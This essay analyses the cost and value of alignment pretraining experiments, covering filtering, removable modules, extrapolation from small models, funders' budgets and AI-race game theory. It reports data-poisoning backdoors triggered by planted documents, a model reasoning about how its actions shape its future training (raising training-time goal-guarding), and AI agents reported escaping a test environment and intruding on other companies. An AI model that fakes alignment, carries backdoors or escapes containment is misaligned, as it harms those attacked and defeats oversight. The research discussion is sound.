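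The study compared its model with two models trained on filtered data and one trained on all the data, averaging the results over three runs. At the same level of performance on general subjects, its model predicted biology text worse than either filtered model, which was the aim. Restoring normal performance on biology took 350 steps of fine-tuning, as many as for the more strictly filtered model. After a leading method for removing knowledge from a trained model, it took only 50 steps. The study's model needed about 5 per cent more compute to reach the same general performance.

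The main advantage over filtering is that the method tolerates wrong labels. In a separate test, the team tried to remove Spanish from models trained on English and Spanish stories, while leaving up to 40 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled. The largest model, with 64 million parameters, kept only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 0.5 to 2 per cent of the unlabelled text. Once the reserved part has learned Spanish from the labelled text, unlabelled Spanish text tends to change that part too.

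*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extends the idea to several subjects at once. A developer might want to offer virology capabilities to a vaccine laboratory, cybersecurity capabilities to a software company, and neither to the public. With filtering, each combination needs its own pretraining run. Roland and colleagues instead trained one network with a small removable module for each subject. Providing five combinations this way costs a fifth as much as training five filtered models.

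They measured a model's knowledge of a subject by comparing it with an ordinary model at different points in its training. A score of 0.6 means the model predicts text on the subject as well as the ordinary model did after 60 per cent of its training. In a small test on children's stories, topics the team kept scored 0.95 on average, against 0.96 with filtering. One topic they removed scored 0.61, against 0.65 with filtering. They then trained a model of 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The modules again matched filtering on both the kept and the removed subjects.

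Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The modules' results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and removal became more effective as the models grew. But the team attacked their models with only about half a million tokens of fine-tuning data per subject, roughly 600 times less than O'Brien and colleagues used, so the results don't show how well the modules would resist a determined attacker.

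Developers may also be able to add removable parts to a finished model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method for mixtures of experts that freezes the parameters all tokens share and trains only the experts and the router, which chooses between them. Hazardous text can change only the router and a designated set of experts, while the hazardous knowledge in the other experts decays during training on general text. If this separation proves as hard to undo as separation built in from the start, developers will have less need to pretrain models for it.

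Researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic took part in several of these studies, but none of the models had more than about 5 billion parameters. This is consistent with the premise that developers seldom use their largest clusters for such work. Competition may not be the reason, though, because a new method usually has to work on small models before anyone would try it on a large one.

### Keeping a record of training

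Some researchers want to know when a trait appears during training, which they can't see in the finished model. They need copies of the model saved along the way, ideally with the text it had been trained on by then. Developers save such copies for their own use, but few publish them.

The Pythia suite, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023, was an early attempt to fill this gap. EleutherAI trained models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the same text in the same order, and published the data and many copies of each model saved during training. The largest took about 2.2 × 10²² FLOP, roughly as much as one of the models Tice and colleagues trained. In 2025, the Allen Institute for AI released OLMo 3, with open models of up to 32 billion parameters, and the Swiss Apertus project released open models of up to 70 billion. The largest K2-Horizon model, from 2026, has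 about 375 billion parameters but uses only a fraction of them for each token.

Copies of a model saved during training can reveal unexpected changes that the final score alone would not show. Tice and colleagues used saved copies to follow their models through midtraining and found that the one with added examples of bad behaviour seemed to become better aligned, even as it trained on more of those examples. They have no clear explanation for this.

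Such a record shows what happened in one run, but not what would have happened with different data. To find that out, a researcher has to repeat the rest of the training from a saved copy of the model, with a change. This costs less than a new run if the copy is from late in training. For example, repeating the midtraining of the largest K2-Horizon model would take roughly 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP and cost about $430,000, compared with $3.4 million for its pretraining. The real cost would be higher because the six-times rule leaves out some of the computation needed to process very long documents.

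Open models also save later researchers from paying to repeat a run. O'Brien and colleagues copied the design of a Pythia model and released their models with checkpoints. Tice and colleagues then used the unfiltered model as their baseline, so they had to pretrain only three of their four models from scratch. This works only if the later experiment can use the earlier one's design and data. It also limits researchers to models well behind the frontier, since even the most expensive K2-Horizon model used less than a hundredth of the compute of the example frontier run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP).

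### What the experiments cost

The table below gives the cost of these studies, calculated with the cost equation and assuming 35 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour. The totals include only the main runs needed for each comparison.

| Study | FLOP per run | Chip-hours per run | Cost per run | Main runs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shilov and colleagues, Wikipedia model | 5.6 × 10¹⁸ | 4.5 | $9 | 12 | $110 |
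| Roland and colleagues, 800 million parameters | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | 62 | $125 | 7 | $900 |
| Gao and colleagues, typical sparse model | 9 × 10¹⁹ | 70 | $140 | many sizes and sparsities | varies |
| Roland and colleagues, 5 billion parameters | 3 × 10²¹ | 2,400 | $4,800 | at least 3 | $14,000 |
| Tice and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²² | 18,500 | $37,000 | 3 new, 1 reused | $110,000 |
| O'Brien and colleagues | 2.3 × 10²² | 18,500 | $37,000 | 4, with 8 final stages | $160,000 |
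| Largest K2-Horizon model | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 million | $3.4 million | 1 | $3.4 million |

Two of the rows depend on assumptions about size. The figure for Gao and colleagues assumes that their usual eight-layer network had standard proportions and was trained once on its 35 billion tokens. It includes computation on the zeros, since the chips still had to process them. The figure for the largest model by Roland and colleagues assumes 20 tokens per parameter, as in their 800-million-parameter model.

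The equation's estimate of 18,500 chip-hours per run is close to what two of the teams reported. O'Brien and colleagues used about 15,600 and Tice and colleagues about 20,000. O'Brien and colleagues report 56 per cent utilisation, but this includes calculations that the chips repeated to save memory. Utilisation was about 41 per cent when counting only the FLOP in the six-times rule.

The total cost of a project is harder to predict. O'Brien and colleagues released models from four versions of the main pretraining stage and eight versions of the final stage. Training them took 2.4 trillion tokens in total, which would cost about $160,000 by the equation. Their compute contract for all the pretraining in the project was $476,000, about three times as much. A higher price per hour could explain part of the difference, and trial or failed runs could explain more. A budget that covers only the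 models in the published comparison is therefore likely to be too small.

The comparison itself also multiplies the cost. A pretraining experiment needs at least two models, one with the change and one without. It may need more to rule out other explanations. If Tice and colleagues had trained only an ordinary model and one with good examples, they could not have compared adding good text with removing bad text. Training each version several times multiplies the cost again:

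total cost = versions × repeats × cost of one run

Repeats matter because two runs with identical settings can still give somewhat different models. Training starts from random parameters, and the order of the data is usually random too. Suppose that chance moves a test score by a standard deviation of σ from run to run. If a team trains each of two versions *r* times, the standard error of the difference between their averages is:

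standard error = σ × √(2 ÷ *r*)

If σ were 3 percentage points, a figure chosen only for illustration, one run of each version would give a standard error of about 4.2 points. The fall from 45 to 9 per cent that Tice and colleagues found would still stand out clearly, but the loss of 2 to 4 points in general ability could easily be chance. Bringing the standard error down to 1 point would take 18 runs of each version, which would cost $1.3 million at $37,000 a run.

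Tice and colleagues' error bars do not settle this, because they show how much the results varied with prompt wording and the order of answer options, not between training runs. The team cites other work suggesting that training is fairly stable from run to run. Shilov and colleagues' runs were about 4,000 times smaller, so they could train each model three times.

Even a modest experiment at frontier size, with four versions of a model and three training runs for each, would cost $9.6 billion at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP per run. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. A developer could spend less by using its latest model as the version without the change, measuring the variation between runs on small models, and paying for a single extra run at about $800 million. If the change affected only the last tenth of training, the developer could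 start from a copy saved before that point and pay about $80 million.

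## Which questions need a frontier-sized run

The argument's first premise is that researchers can settle some alignment questions only by pretraining models at or near frontier size. The cheaper alternative is to train a series of small models, measure an effect at each size and extrapolate to larger models. That works when small models show the effect and it changes smoothly with size.

### Extending a trend from small models

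Developers already choose settings such as the learning rate this way. Alignment researchers can do the same for a change in training data. Suppose a team trains a model with and without the change at four sizes, from 2 × 10¹⁹ to 2 × 10²² FLOP, each ten times the last. They measure the gap between the two versions at each size and fit a straight line to the gap against the logarithm of compute. Random variation between runs then gives the forecast a standard error of:

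forecast error = error at one size × √(1 ÷ *n* + (*x*\* − *x̄*)² ÷ Σ(*xᵢ* − *x̄*)²)

Here *n* is the number of sizes, *xᵢ* is the base-10 logarithm of the compute at each size, *x̄* is the average of those logarithms and *x*\* is the logarithm for the target. For a target of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the square root is about 2.7. If the gap at each size has a standard error of 4.2 percentage points, as in the earlier illustration, the forecast has a standard error of about 11 points.

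That is precise enough to confirm a fall of 36 points, like the one Tice and colleagues found, but not a fall of two or three points. The series would cost about $71,000 at the central rates, compared with $800 million for a single frontier run. Training every model four times would halve the error and raise the cost to about $285,000.

The formula covers only random noise. The bigger risk is its assumption that the straight line continues for more than four further powers of ten.

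Research on poisoned training data shows how much can be learned by training models of several sizes. An attacker poisons the data by planting documents that make the model misbehave when it sees a trigger phrase. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make attacks on large models impractical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption on models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, each trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. The number of planted documents needed hardly changed with model size. At every size 250 were enough and 100 were not, although 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's.

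One model trained on one amount of data could not have shown this, because a fixed number is also a fixed percentage when the amount of data doesn't change. Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of data, to separate the effect of more data from that of a larger model. They trained each configuration three times, for a total of 72 models, which would cost about $400,000 at the central rates. Their runs covered a 900-fold range of compute, and the example frontier run uses 25,000 times as much as the largest of them. The behaviour was also very simple (the model produced gibberish), and they did not test whether it would survive post-training.

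Filtering seems to follow a smooth trend too. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, deleting individual tokens instead of whole documents. Their largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. By this measure, filtering became more effective as models grew. The 7,000 figure is probably rough, because their largest model used less than 7,000 times the compute of their smallest.

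The same experiments show where small models stop being useful. Rathi and Radford could measure prediction error at every size, but their smaller models did so badly on medical exam questions, even without filtering, that the scores could not be used to measure the effect of filtering. They chose medicine because they could not afford to train models large enough to show dangerous capabilities.

### An alignment effect that grew with size

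*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) reports an alignment question whose answer changed between two model sizes. The team had a language model write short first-person comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, judging each document by a written set of principles. One version of their model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, and another was trained on them only in the final stage.

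They then gave both versions dilemmas about AI conduct that the training had not covered. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, the early version chose the risky option about 4 percentage points less often than the late one. With 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens, the difference was 19 points. The early version's lead on the harder questions about the principles grew from 7 points to 14. But on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), the late version did as well or slightly better at both sizes.

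A team that had trained only the smaller models would have concluded that timing hardly matters for the dilemmas, much as Tice and colleagues did for their late examples. This is good evidence that small experiments can mislead, but weaker evidence that frontier-sized runs are needed, because the larger models would cost only about $14,000 each at the central rates.

Two model sizes are also too few to support a forecast. A straight line through the differences of 4 and 19 points reaches 94 points at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would require the late version to choose the risky option almost every time. The trend must flatten somewhere, but the data do not show where. The larger models were also trained on nearly three times as many tokens per parameter, which may explain part of the growth in the difference.

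The mix of pretraining data might instead matter less as models grow, if more tasks are easy for larger models. In the artificial language that Askin and colleagues used to study emergent misalignment, a larger share of misaligned examples in pretraining roughly doubled the spread of misalignment on the hardest task, from about 7 to 15 per cent, but made almost no difference on the easiest.

Askin and colleagues did not test this in ordinary language because they considered changing the pretraining data of existing models "computationally infeasible". One pretraining run in their artificial language took about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about 30 cents of chip time. But results from arbitrary answers cannot go on the same trend line as results from real models.

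Whether an experiment is feasible depends on who is paying. A few runs at $37,000 each may be out of reach for a university group but would be a trivial expense for a frontier developer. Someone with a moderate budget could therefore answer much of this question without a frontier run.

### Behaviour that appears only in capable models

Extrapolation fails when small models do not show the behaviour at all. In October 2026, Højmark and Newman of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, described such a case in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. They found that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned without prompting about how its actions would affect its later training. In their examples, the model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers wanted. But a misaligned model that reasoned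 this way could behave well during training to keep its goals, then act on them afterwards.

Two-choice questions like those Tice and colleagues used cannot show whether a model would work out such a strategy itself, because that takes long and fairly sophisticated reasoning.

It is less clear that pretraining is responsible. Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the behaviour grew out of reinforcement learning, as the model learned to reason about what would earn a high score. OpenAI also observed elaborate reasoning about tests and training by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities. If that guess is right, researchers could study much of the behaviour by repeating the reinforcement learning on an existing pretrained model. They would need new pretraining only to test whether some kind of text, such as descriptions of how developers train and test models, makes the behaviour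 more likely.

Heavy post-training creates a second problem for small experiments, because it may erase the effects of pretraining. The effects that Tice and colleagues found survived post-training in a weaker form, but their fine-tuning used only about 4 billion tokens, less than 1 per cent of the pretraining total. They also trained the models on pairs of better and worse answers, but did not use large-scale reinforcement learning. Minder and colleagues point out that some developers now use about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

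Minder and colleagues' results show how much can depend on the later stages. The early version's advantage on the dilemmas appeared only when the fine-tuning answers were in the same style as the pretraining comments. Further training on chemistry material made all the finished models less aligned, although the early version kept its lead. It is still unknown whether that lead would survive heavy reinforcement learning. A mid-sized model might be enough to find out, provided it can succeed at some of the tasks, since reinforcement learning has no successes to strengthen in a model that always fails.

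### Three ways to get evidence at frontier size

When a question needs a very large model, a developer can do a dedicated run, add a change to a run that is going ahead anyway, or train a branch from a copy of the model saved late in an earlier run. The table compares the costs of these options for a frontier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at the central rates.

| Method | Extra compute cost | Model for comparison | What it can show |
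|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated run | about $800 million | the developer's latest model | the effect of any change, including one to the network or to the earliest data |
| Change in a scheduled run | up to $8 million, if it replaces 1% of the data | usually none | effects on randomly chosen items, or that a safeguard failed |
| Branch covering the last tenth | about $80 million | the original run | the effect of a late change |
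| Branch covering the last hundredth | about $8 million | the original run | the effect of a very late change |

A dedicated run gives the clearest answer if it copies everything in the latest model's training except the factor being tested. It also has the highest opportunity cost.

Adding a change to a scheduled run costs little, but a developer will worry about damaging the product. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) tested for such damage by running ten experiments in one training run of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, altering 1.8 per cent of the training data in total. Five of the experiments repeated earlier studies and got broadly the same results. On questions unrelated to the experiments, the model scored 55.2 per cent, against 55.5 per cent for a model of the same design trained without them.

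Running several experiments together is valid only if none of them affects the outcome of another. To check this, Bordt and Pawelczyk took a copy of the model saved partway through training, trained it briefly on the data for one experiment, and measured the outcomes of all the experiments. They repeated this for each of the others and found no significant interference. The same method did detect links between ordinary benchmarks: training on the answers to one science benchmark raised the score on a harder one by 6.2 points. They recommend the approach for small changes to the data and advise caution when two experiments target similar behaviour, as two attempts to make a model more honest would.

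Bordt and Pawelczyk could compare their model with an existing one trained without the experiments. A frontier developer would normally have no such model and would have to pay for a second run. But one comparison run could serve all ten experiments, which would lower the cost to about $80 million each.

For some questions, researchers can avoid a second run by choosing at random what goes into the first. *Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) introduced a way to do this for memorisation, in which researchers sort book passages at random into groups and repeat each group a set number of times, from 1 to 128. The Swiss team behind *Apertus* (2025) used this method when training their 70-billion-parameter model and kept one group out of the data for comparison. The model reproduced the repeated passages no better than unrelated text from the same collection. Since every passage went through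 the same training, the result does not show which features of that training prevented memorisation.

This works for facts and passages because a run can contain thousands of them, but it does not work for a general tendency such as deceptiveness, because the run produces only one model. The developer could compare that model with a forecast from smaller ones, or with its predecessor, but any other change in the design could explain a difference. A failure is easier to interpret because it requires no comparison. If a developer filters its data to prevent a behaviour and the new model still shows it, the filter did not prevent it.

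A branch comes with a comparison, since the original run continued from the same saved copy without the change. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) gives a small-scale example, in which branches differed only in the text used for the last part of pretraining and then had identical post-training. That post-training weakened a learned refusal habit more in some branches than in others.

Very short branches can sometimes replace full runs. Souly and colleagues resumed training a 6.9-billion-parameter model from its halfway point for 300 steps, about 0.2 per cent of a full run, and again found that the number of planted documents mattered more than their percentage. But the effect slowly faded when they continued training on clean data, so measuring it right after the change can overstate how much would remain in a finished model. A late branch also cannot show what would have happened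 if the model had never read some text, or had read it from the start, and that difference was the one that mattered for the dilemmas in Minder and colleagues' larger experiment.

### When a dedicated run is worth its price

Since cheaper methods can answer many of these questions, a developer should pay for a dedicated run only when it would lead to a sufficiently better decision. As a rule:

*p* × *V* > *C*

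*C* is how much more the dedicated run costs than the best cheaper experiment. *p* is the chance that the run's result would change a decision that the cheaper experiment would not have changed, and *V* is the value of that change.

A developer might be deciding whether to add examples of good AI behaviour throughout its next pretraining run or only at the end. Adding them throughout replaces perhaps 1 per cent of the data, which costs at most $8 million in lost training. If a series of small experiments leaves the developer unsure, it can add them throughout anyway. A dedicated frontier-sized run to settle the question would then save at most $8 million and cost $800 million. Adding the examples could cost the developer more if it reduced the model's general ability, but repeated runs of smaller models would be a much cheaper way to check for that.

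The case for a frontier-sized run is stronger when a developer wants to know whether removing text about AI training would stop a model from reasoning about its own training. Very small models are unlikely to show this behaviour, and a late branch would start from a model already trained on that text. The developer could first filter the data for a scheduled run. If the new model still reasoned about its training, the developer would know that the filter hadn't stopped the behaviour. If the behaviour disappeared, the cause could be the filter or any other change since the last model.

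A dedicated run would be worth considering only then, and it would have to include the reinforcement learning. If that stage cost as much as pretraining, the total would be about $1.6 billion. If the run had a one-in-five chance of changing the decision, the change would have to be worth more than $8 billion to justify the cost. It could be worth that much if the developer planned to rely on the filter as a main defence against a model that hides its goals.

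Even this experiment may not need a frontier-sized model, because the developer only needs a model as large as the smallest one that shows the behaviour. Z.ai has produced a model that reasons about its own training, and its research compute for the year to June 2025 cost roughly a quarter as much as the example frontier run, though its spending has probably grown since. If 10²⁵ FLOP of pretraining and a reinforcement learning stage that cost the same were enough, two versions would cost about $64 million, and the better decision would have to be worth only $320 million. Premise 1 would then hold only for behaviour that models of that size do not show.

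## Who can pay, and what competition does to the choice

Very few organisations could spend $64 million, the price of the last example above, on a single alignment experiment. Premise 2 is that those few mostly choose not to, because they are in a race.

### Payers and their budgets

For several payers, the table compares their resources with the cost of a large open-weight model of the same origin. Each cost covers only the final pretraining run, at the central rates.

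| Payer | Recent budget or grant | Large open model | FLOP | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developers | Anthropic: nearly $10 billion of compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 | Meta's Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | $61 million |
| Smaller commercial developers | Z.ai: $216 million of research compute in the year to June 2025 | Z.ai's GLM-4.5, 32 billion active parameters | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | $7 million |
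| Public supercomputers | Swiss AI Initiative: a first grant of more than 10 million chip-hours on the Alps machine | Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | $10 million |
| Large non-profits | Allen Institute for AI: $152 million over five years from the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia | OLMo 3, 32 billion parameters | about 10²⁴ | under $2 million |
| Small research groups | O'Brien and colleagues: a compute contract of $476,000 | their filtered models, 6.9 billion parameters | 2.3 × 10²² | $37,000 |
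| Philanthropic funders | Open Philanthropy: a 2025 call worth about $40 million for technical safety research | none of their own | – | – |

Anthropic keeps its models' weights private, so the first row uses a Meta model instead. Cash does not limit a company of this size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A dedicated $800 million frontier run would use about 0.6 per cent of that.

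Smaller developers can afford much less. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. The $64 million experiment would use 30 per cent of Z.ai's research compute for a year.

The Swiss grant would cover one run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP is not feasible, because Alps has only a little over 10,000 suitable chips and would need more than four years to finish it. No other scientist in the country could use the machine during that time.

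The Allen Institute's award is about $30 million a year, which has to cover people as well as chips. A rich university can afford more computation. The 32-billion-parameter model in the K2-Horizon project, from a university in Abu Dhabi, took about four times as much as OLMo 3. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) could have bought two runs of 10²⁵ FLOP with the money in its 2025 call, leaving $8 million for the rest of the field.

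Much of the world's AI compute is outside the leading laboratories. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of it at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. A government could in principle rent the hardware for a very large alignment experiment, but it would still lack the training recipe, the engineers and a frontier model to compare the result with.

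Public and charitable funders can therefore pay for training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP if they give up most other spending. They are not in a race, while the companies that could pay for much larger runs are competing with each other.

### How a large developer divides its compute

Anthropic treats its chips as one pool, so a safety team that wants a pretraining run must compete for compute with the people building the next product. The company has published figures on how it divides research compute for only one period, 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety work used about 6 per cent, and research led by AI systems used about 12 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

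One week may not be typical, and compute is an imperfect measure of effort. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news story on the release. For example, fifty researchers probing a finished model may use fewer chips than five people pretraining one.

The figure also depends on what the company counts as capability research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition for regulation and accept that no definition can track exactly what improves a model. They would rather count harmless work as capability research than let capability research pass as something else, but a developer describing its own record has an incentive to undercount it.

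Outside recommendations are much higher than 6 per cent. Gan cites a 2024 call by Bengio and colleagues for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) suggests a promise to devote 25 per cent of compute to safety once models reach 205 on a capability index where the strongest public model scored 169 at the time. The 25 per cent figure comes from a loose comparison with the cost of safety in nuclear plants.

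In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work on controlling AI systems more capable than people, and pledged 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years. Both leaders left in May 2024 and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. Fortune reported, citing unnamed sources, that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the company never delivered the promised share. OpenAI later told US senators that the pledge covered safety work across the company and had never been meant for that team alone.

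Nothing in the pledge let an outsider check which account was right. Its wording also made it much smaller than it sounded. "Secured by then" fixed the amount in 2023, while OpenAI's compute went on growing. If compute grows by a factor of *g* each year, and the developer sets aside 20 per cent of its starting capacity for *T* years, the safety share of all compute over the period is:

share = 0.2 × *T* × ln *g* ÷ (*g*^*T* − 1)

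Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute spending grows about threefold a year. With *g* = 3 and *T* = 4, the share is 1.1 per cent. The share would be higher if "secured" included chips on order, and lower if compute grew faster than spending because chips got cheaper. Either way, OpenAI could have fully kept its promise and still spent a far smaller proportion on alignment than Anthropic reports for July 2026.

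In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes to address the lack of evidence with regular, externally audited reports on how each company uses its compute. Such reports would show whether a developer had kept a promise about safety compute, but not whether it had spent any of that compute on pretraining.

Developers do find compute for safety when a failure would hurt them directly. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies. The next month, it said that new safety monitoring added about 20 per cent to its compute use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). Monitoring protects the company that pays for it, whereas a pretraining experiment may help competitors as much as the company that runs it.

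### Two developers and one costly experiment

Suppose two developers are level in a race, and each could run an experiment that would teach both of them something about making models safer. The figures here are invented, in millions of dollars:

- Each experiment is worth *b* = 60 to each developer, whoever runs it.
- It costs the developer that runs it *k* = 40 in chips and staff.
- A developer that runs one while its rival doesn't falls behind and loses *d* = 50 in future business, which the rival gains.

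If both developers run an experiment, each gets the benefit of two but pays for one, and the delays cancel out, so each ends up with 60 + 60 − 40 = 80. A developer that runs one alone ends up with 60 − 40 − 50 = −30, while its rival gets 60 + 50 = 110.

| | Rival runs its experiment | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer runs its experiment** | 80 each | −30 for the developer, 110 for the rival |
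| **Developer does not** | 110 for the developer, −30 for the rival | 0 each |

A developer does better by sitting out whether its rival runs an experiment (110 against 80) or doesn't (0 against −30). So neither runs one, though each would much prefer the 80 it would get if both did. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A developer acting alone runs its experiment only if *b* > *k* + *d*, even though the pair would gain from running both whenever 2*b* > *k*.

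A longer lead can remove the problem. If the leader is far enough ahead that it would lose only 10 from the delay, it still gains 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 by running the experiment alone, so it runs the experiment whatever the rival does.

If each developer keeps its results secret, it still gets a benefit of 60 from its own experiments, so its decision does not change. But the gain to each developer when both run experiments drops from 80 to 20, because each learns only from its own. The gain can drop further because part of a safety method's value may come from the rival adopting it, since a disaster caused by one company's model would hurt the whole industry. If that part is 20 of the 60, secrecy leaves each developer with 40 − 40 = 0, and the experiments are no longer worth running even by agreement.

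This kind of secrecy is normal in the industry. When METR, an organisation that assesses AI risks, examined research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic wanted to withhold "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". A full report on a frontier pretraining experiment would expose such information, including the data mix and training settings.

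The dilemma also gets worse as more parties share the benefit. If an experiment is still worth 120 to the industry but six developers share that value equally, each gets 20, which is less than the cost of 40 even without a race. This calculation leaves out the benefit to the public.

An outside payer could change the outcome for much less than the experiment's full cost. In the original example, the developer falls 30 short whether or not its rival takes part, so a subsidy slightly above 30 would be enough. The charities and public bodies in the first table might do more good by covering such a gap for a large developer than by training their own models, provided the developer published its findings.

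### What models of the race add

A two-by-two table leaves out how fast competitors choose to go, how many there are and what each can observe about the others. Three groups of economists modelled these factors in 2026, using general safety effort or development speed instead of a single experiment.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a stock of resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work at or above human level. When the same total resources are spread over more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Above a critical number of companies, they all keep racing even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value, because a company that dropped out would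 lose its chance of winning and still suffer from a catastrophe.

In their model, giving every company more compute always brings the goal closer, but the effect on risk depends on the same critical number of competitors. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that with few competitors, companies may spend enough of the extra compute on safety to lower the risk. With many competitors, more compute raises the risk. Restricting compute is therefore not always the safer policy, at least in this model.

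*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three developers choosing what share of compute to put into capability research during a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The period lasts 18 months if the developers race, and 69 months if they follow a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff.

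The gap comes from how each side values a month of delay. Gan measures this as the fall in cumulative catastrophe hazard that one more month would bring. Racing developers keep speeding up until that value reaches:

*N* × *r* + κ × (*N* − 1) × π

Here *N* is the number of developers, *r* is their monthly discount rate, and π is the share of the industry's total value that goes to the winner. κ measures how strongly the market rewards arriving early, with each month of head start multiplying a developer's odds of winning by *e*^κ. With Gan's values of 3, 0.25 per cent, 0.5 and 0.075, the sum is about 8.3 per cent a month. Developers acting together would stop speeding up at *r* alone, or 0.25 per cent. The first part of the sum, 0.75 per cent, reflects impatience and the fact that each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates, and the rest comes from competition for the winner's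 share.

These numbers describe a scenario. Gan chose κ so that racing developers would put half their compute into capability research, rather than estimating it from data, and took the 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project. If that chance is 25 per cent instead, competition accounts for 44 to 69 per cent of the difference in risk between racing and the common rule, depending on the method, compared with 65 to 91 per cent in the main case.

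Gan's contest can still put a rough price on the delays worked out earlier. For a short delay, a developer loses about:

loss = prize × κ × *p* × (1 − *p*) × delay in months

where *p* is its chance of winning. Take three equal developers and an invented prize of $100 billion. The five-day delay from an experiment of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP then costs about $270 million, and the 2.4-hour delay from one of 10²⁵ FLOP about $5.5 million. In both cases the race adds roughly a third to the price of the chips. With a prize of $1 trillion, it would more than triple the price, so a large part of premise 2 turns on how much the developers think they are racing for.

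Under the same formula, a short lead gives a developer room for experiments only if a lead that small is nearly decisive. With κ at 0.075, a developer three months ahead of a single rival has only a 56 per cent chance of winning, and a day's delay reduces that chance almost as much as it would if the two were level. If κ were 1, the same lead would give it a 95 per cent chance, and a day's delay would reduce that chance by less than a fifth as much as in a tie.

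People may not calculate this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), human players chose between safe and unsafe moves in a simplified race. An opponent's unsafe move in one round strongly predicted that the player would make one in the next. This was a low-stakes laboratory experiment, but it suggests that one company's shortcuts can spread to its competitors.

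Restraint might spread as well, though the models differ on how far. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that if a company can credibly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's main case, rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets much less than it would from a common rule. When *N* developers start from equal positions in his model, restraint by one encourages restraint by the others only if the prize exceeds *N* × (*N* − 2) times what each company is worth without it. This condition always holds with two developers. With three, the prize must be more than three times that worth, and with five, more than fifteen times.

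*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and change speed at any moment. Safety advances at a steady rate *g*, a fraction of the companies' top speed. Once the more advanced company's capability exceeds the level of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit grows at a rate α with its own capability and shrinks at a rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on the effective hazard, a single number that measures how dangerous a race would be.

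| Effective hazard | What the companies do |
|---|---|
| below (1 − *g*) × (α − β) | They race, and neither would stick to a slower pace |
| between the two limits | Racing and keeping pace with safety can each sustain itself |
| above (1 − *g*) × α | Keeping pace can sustain itself, and permanent racing cannot |

In one of their examples, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, which puts the limits at 0.5 and 1. The hazard is 0.9, so the companies are in the middle band. If its rival never slows down, a company that does gets 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing. If both kept pace with safety, each would get 16 per cent more. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma above, neither company gains by cheating if its rival would notice and respond, so they need confidence in each other more than a penalty.

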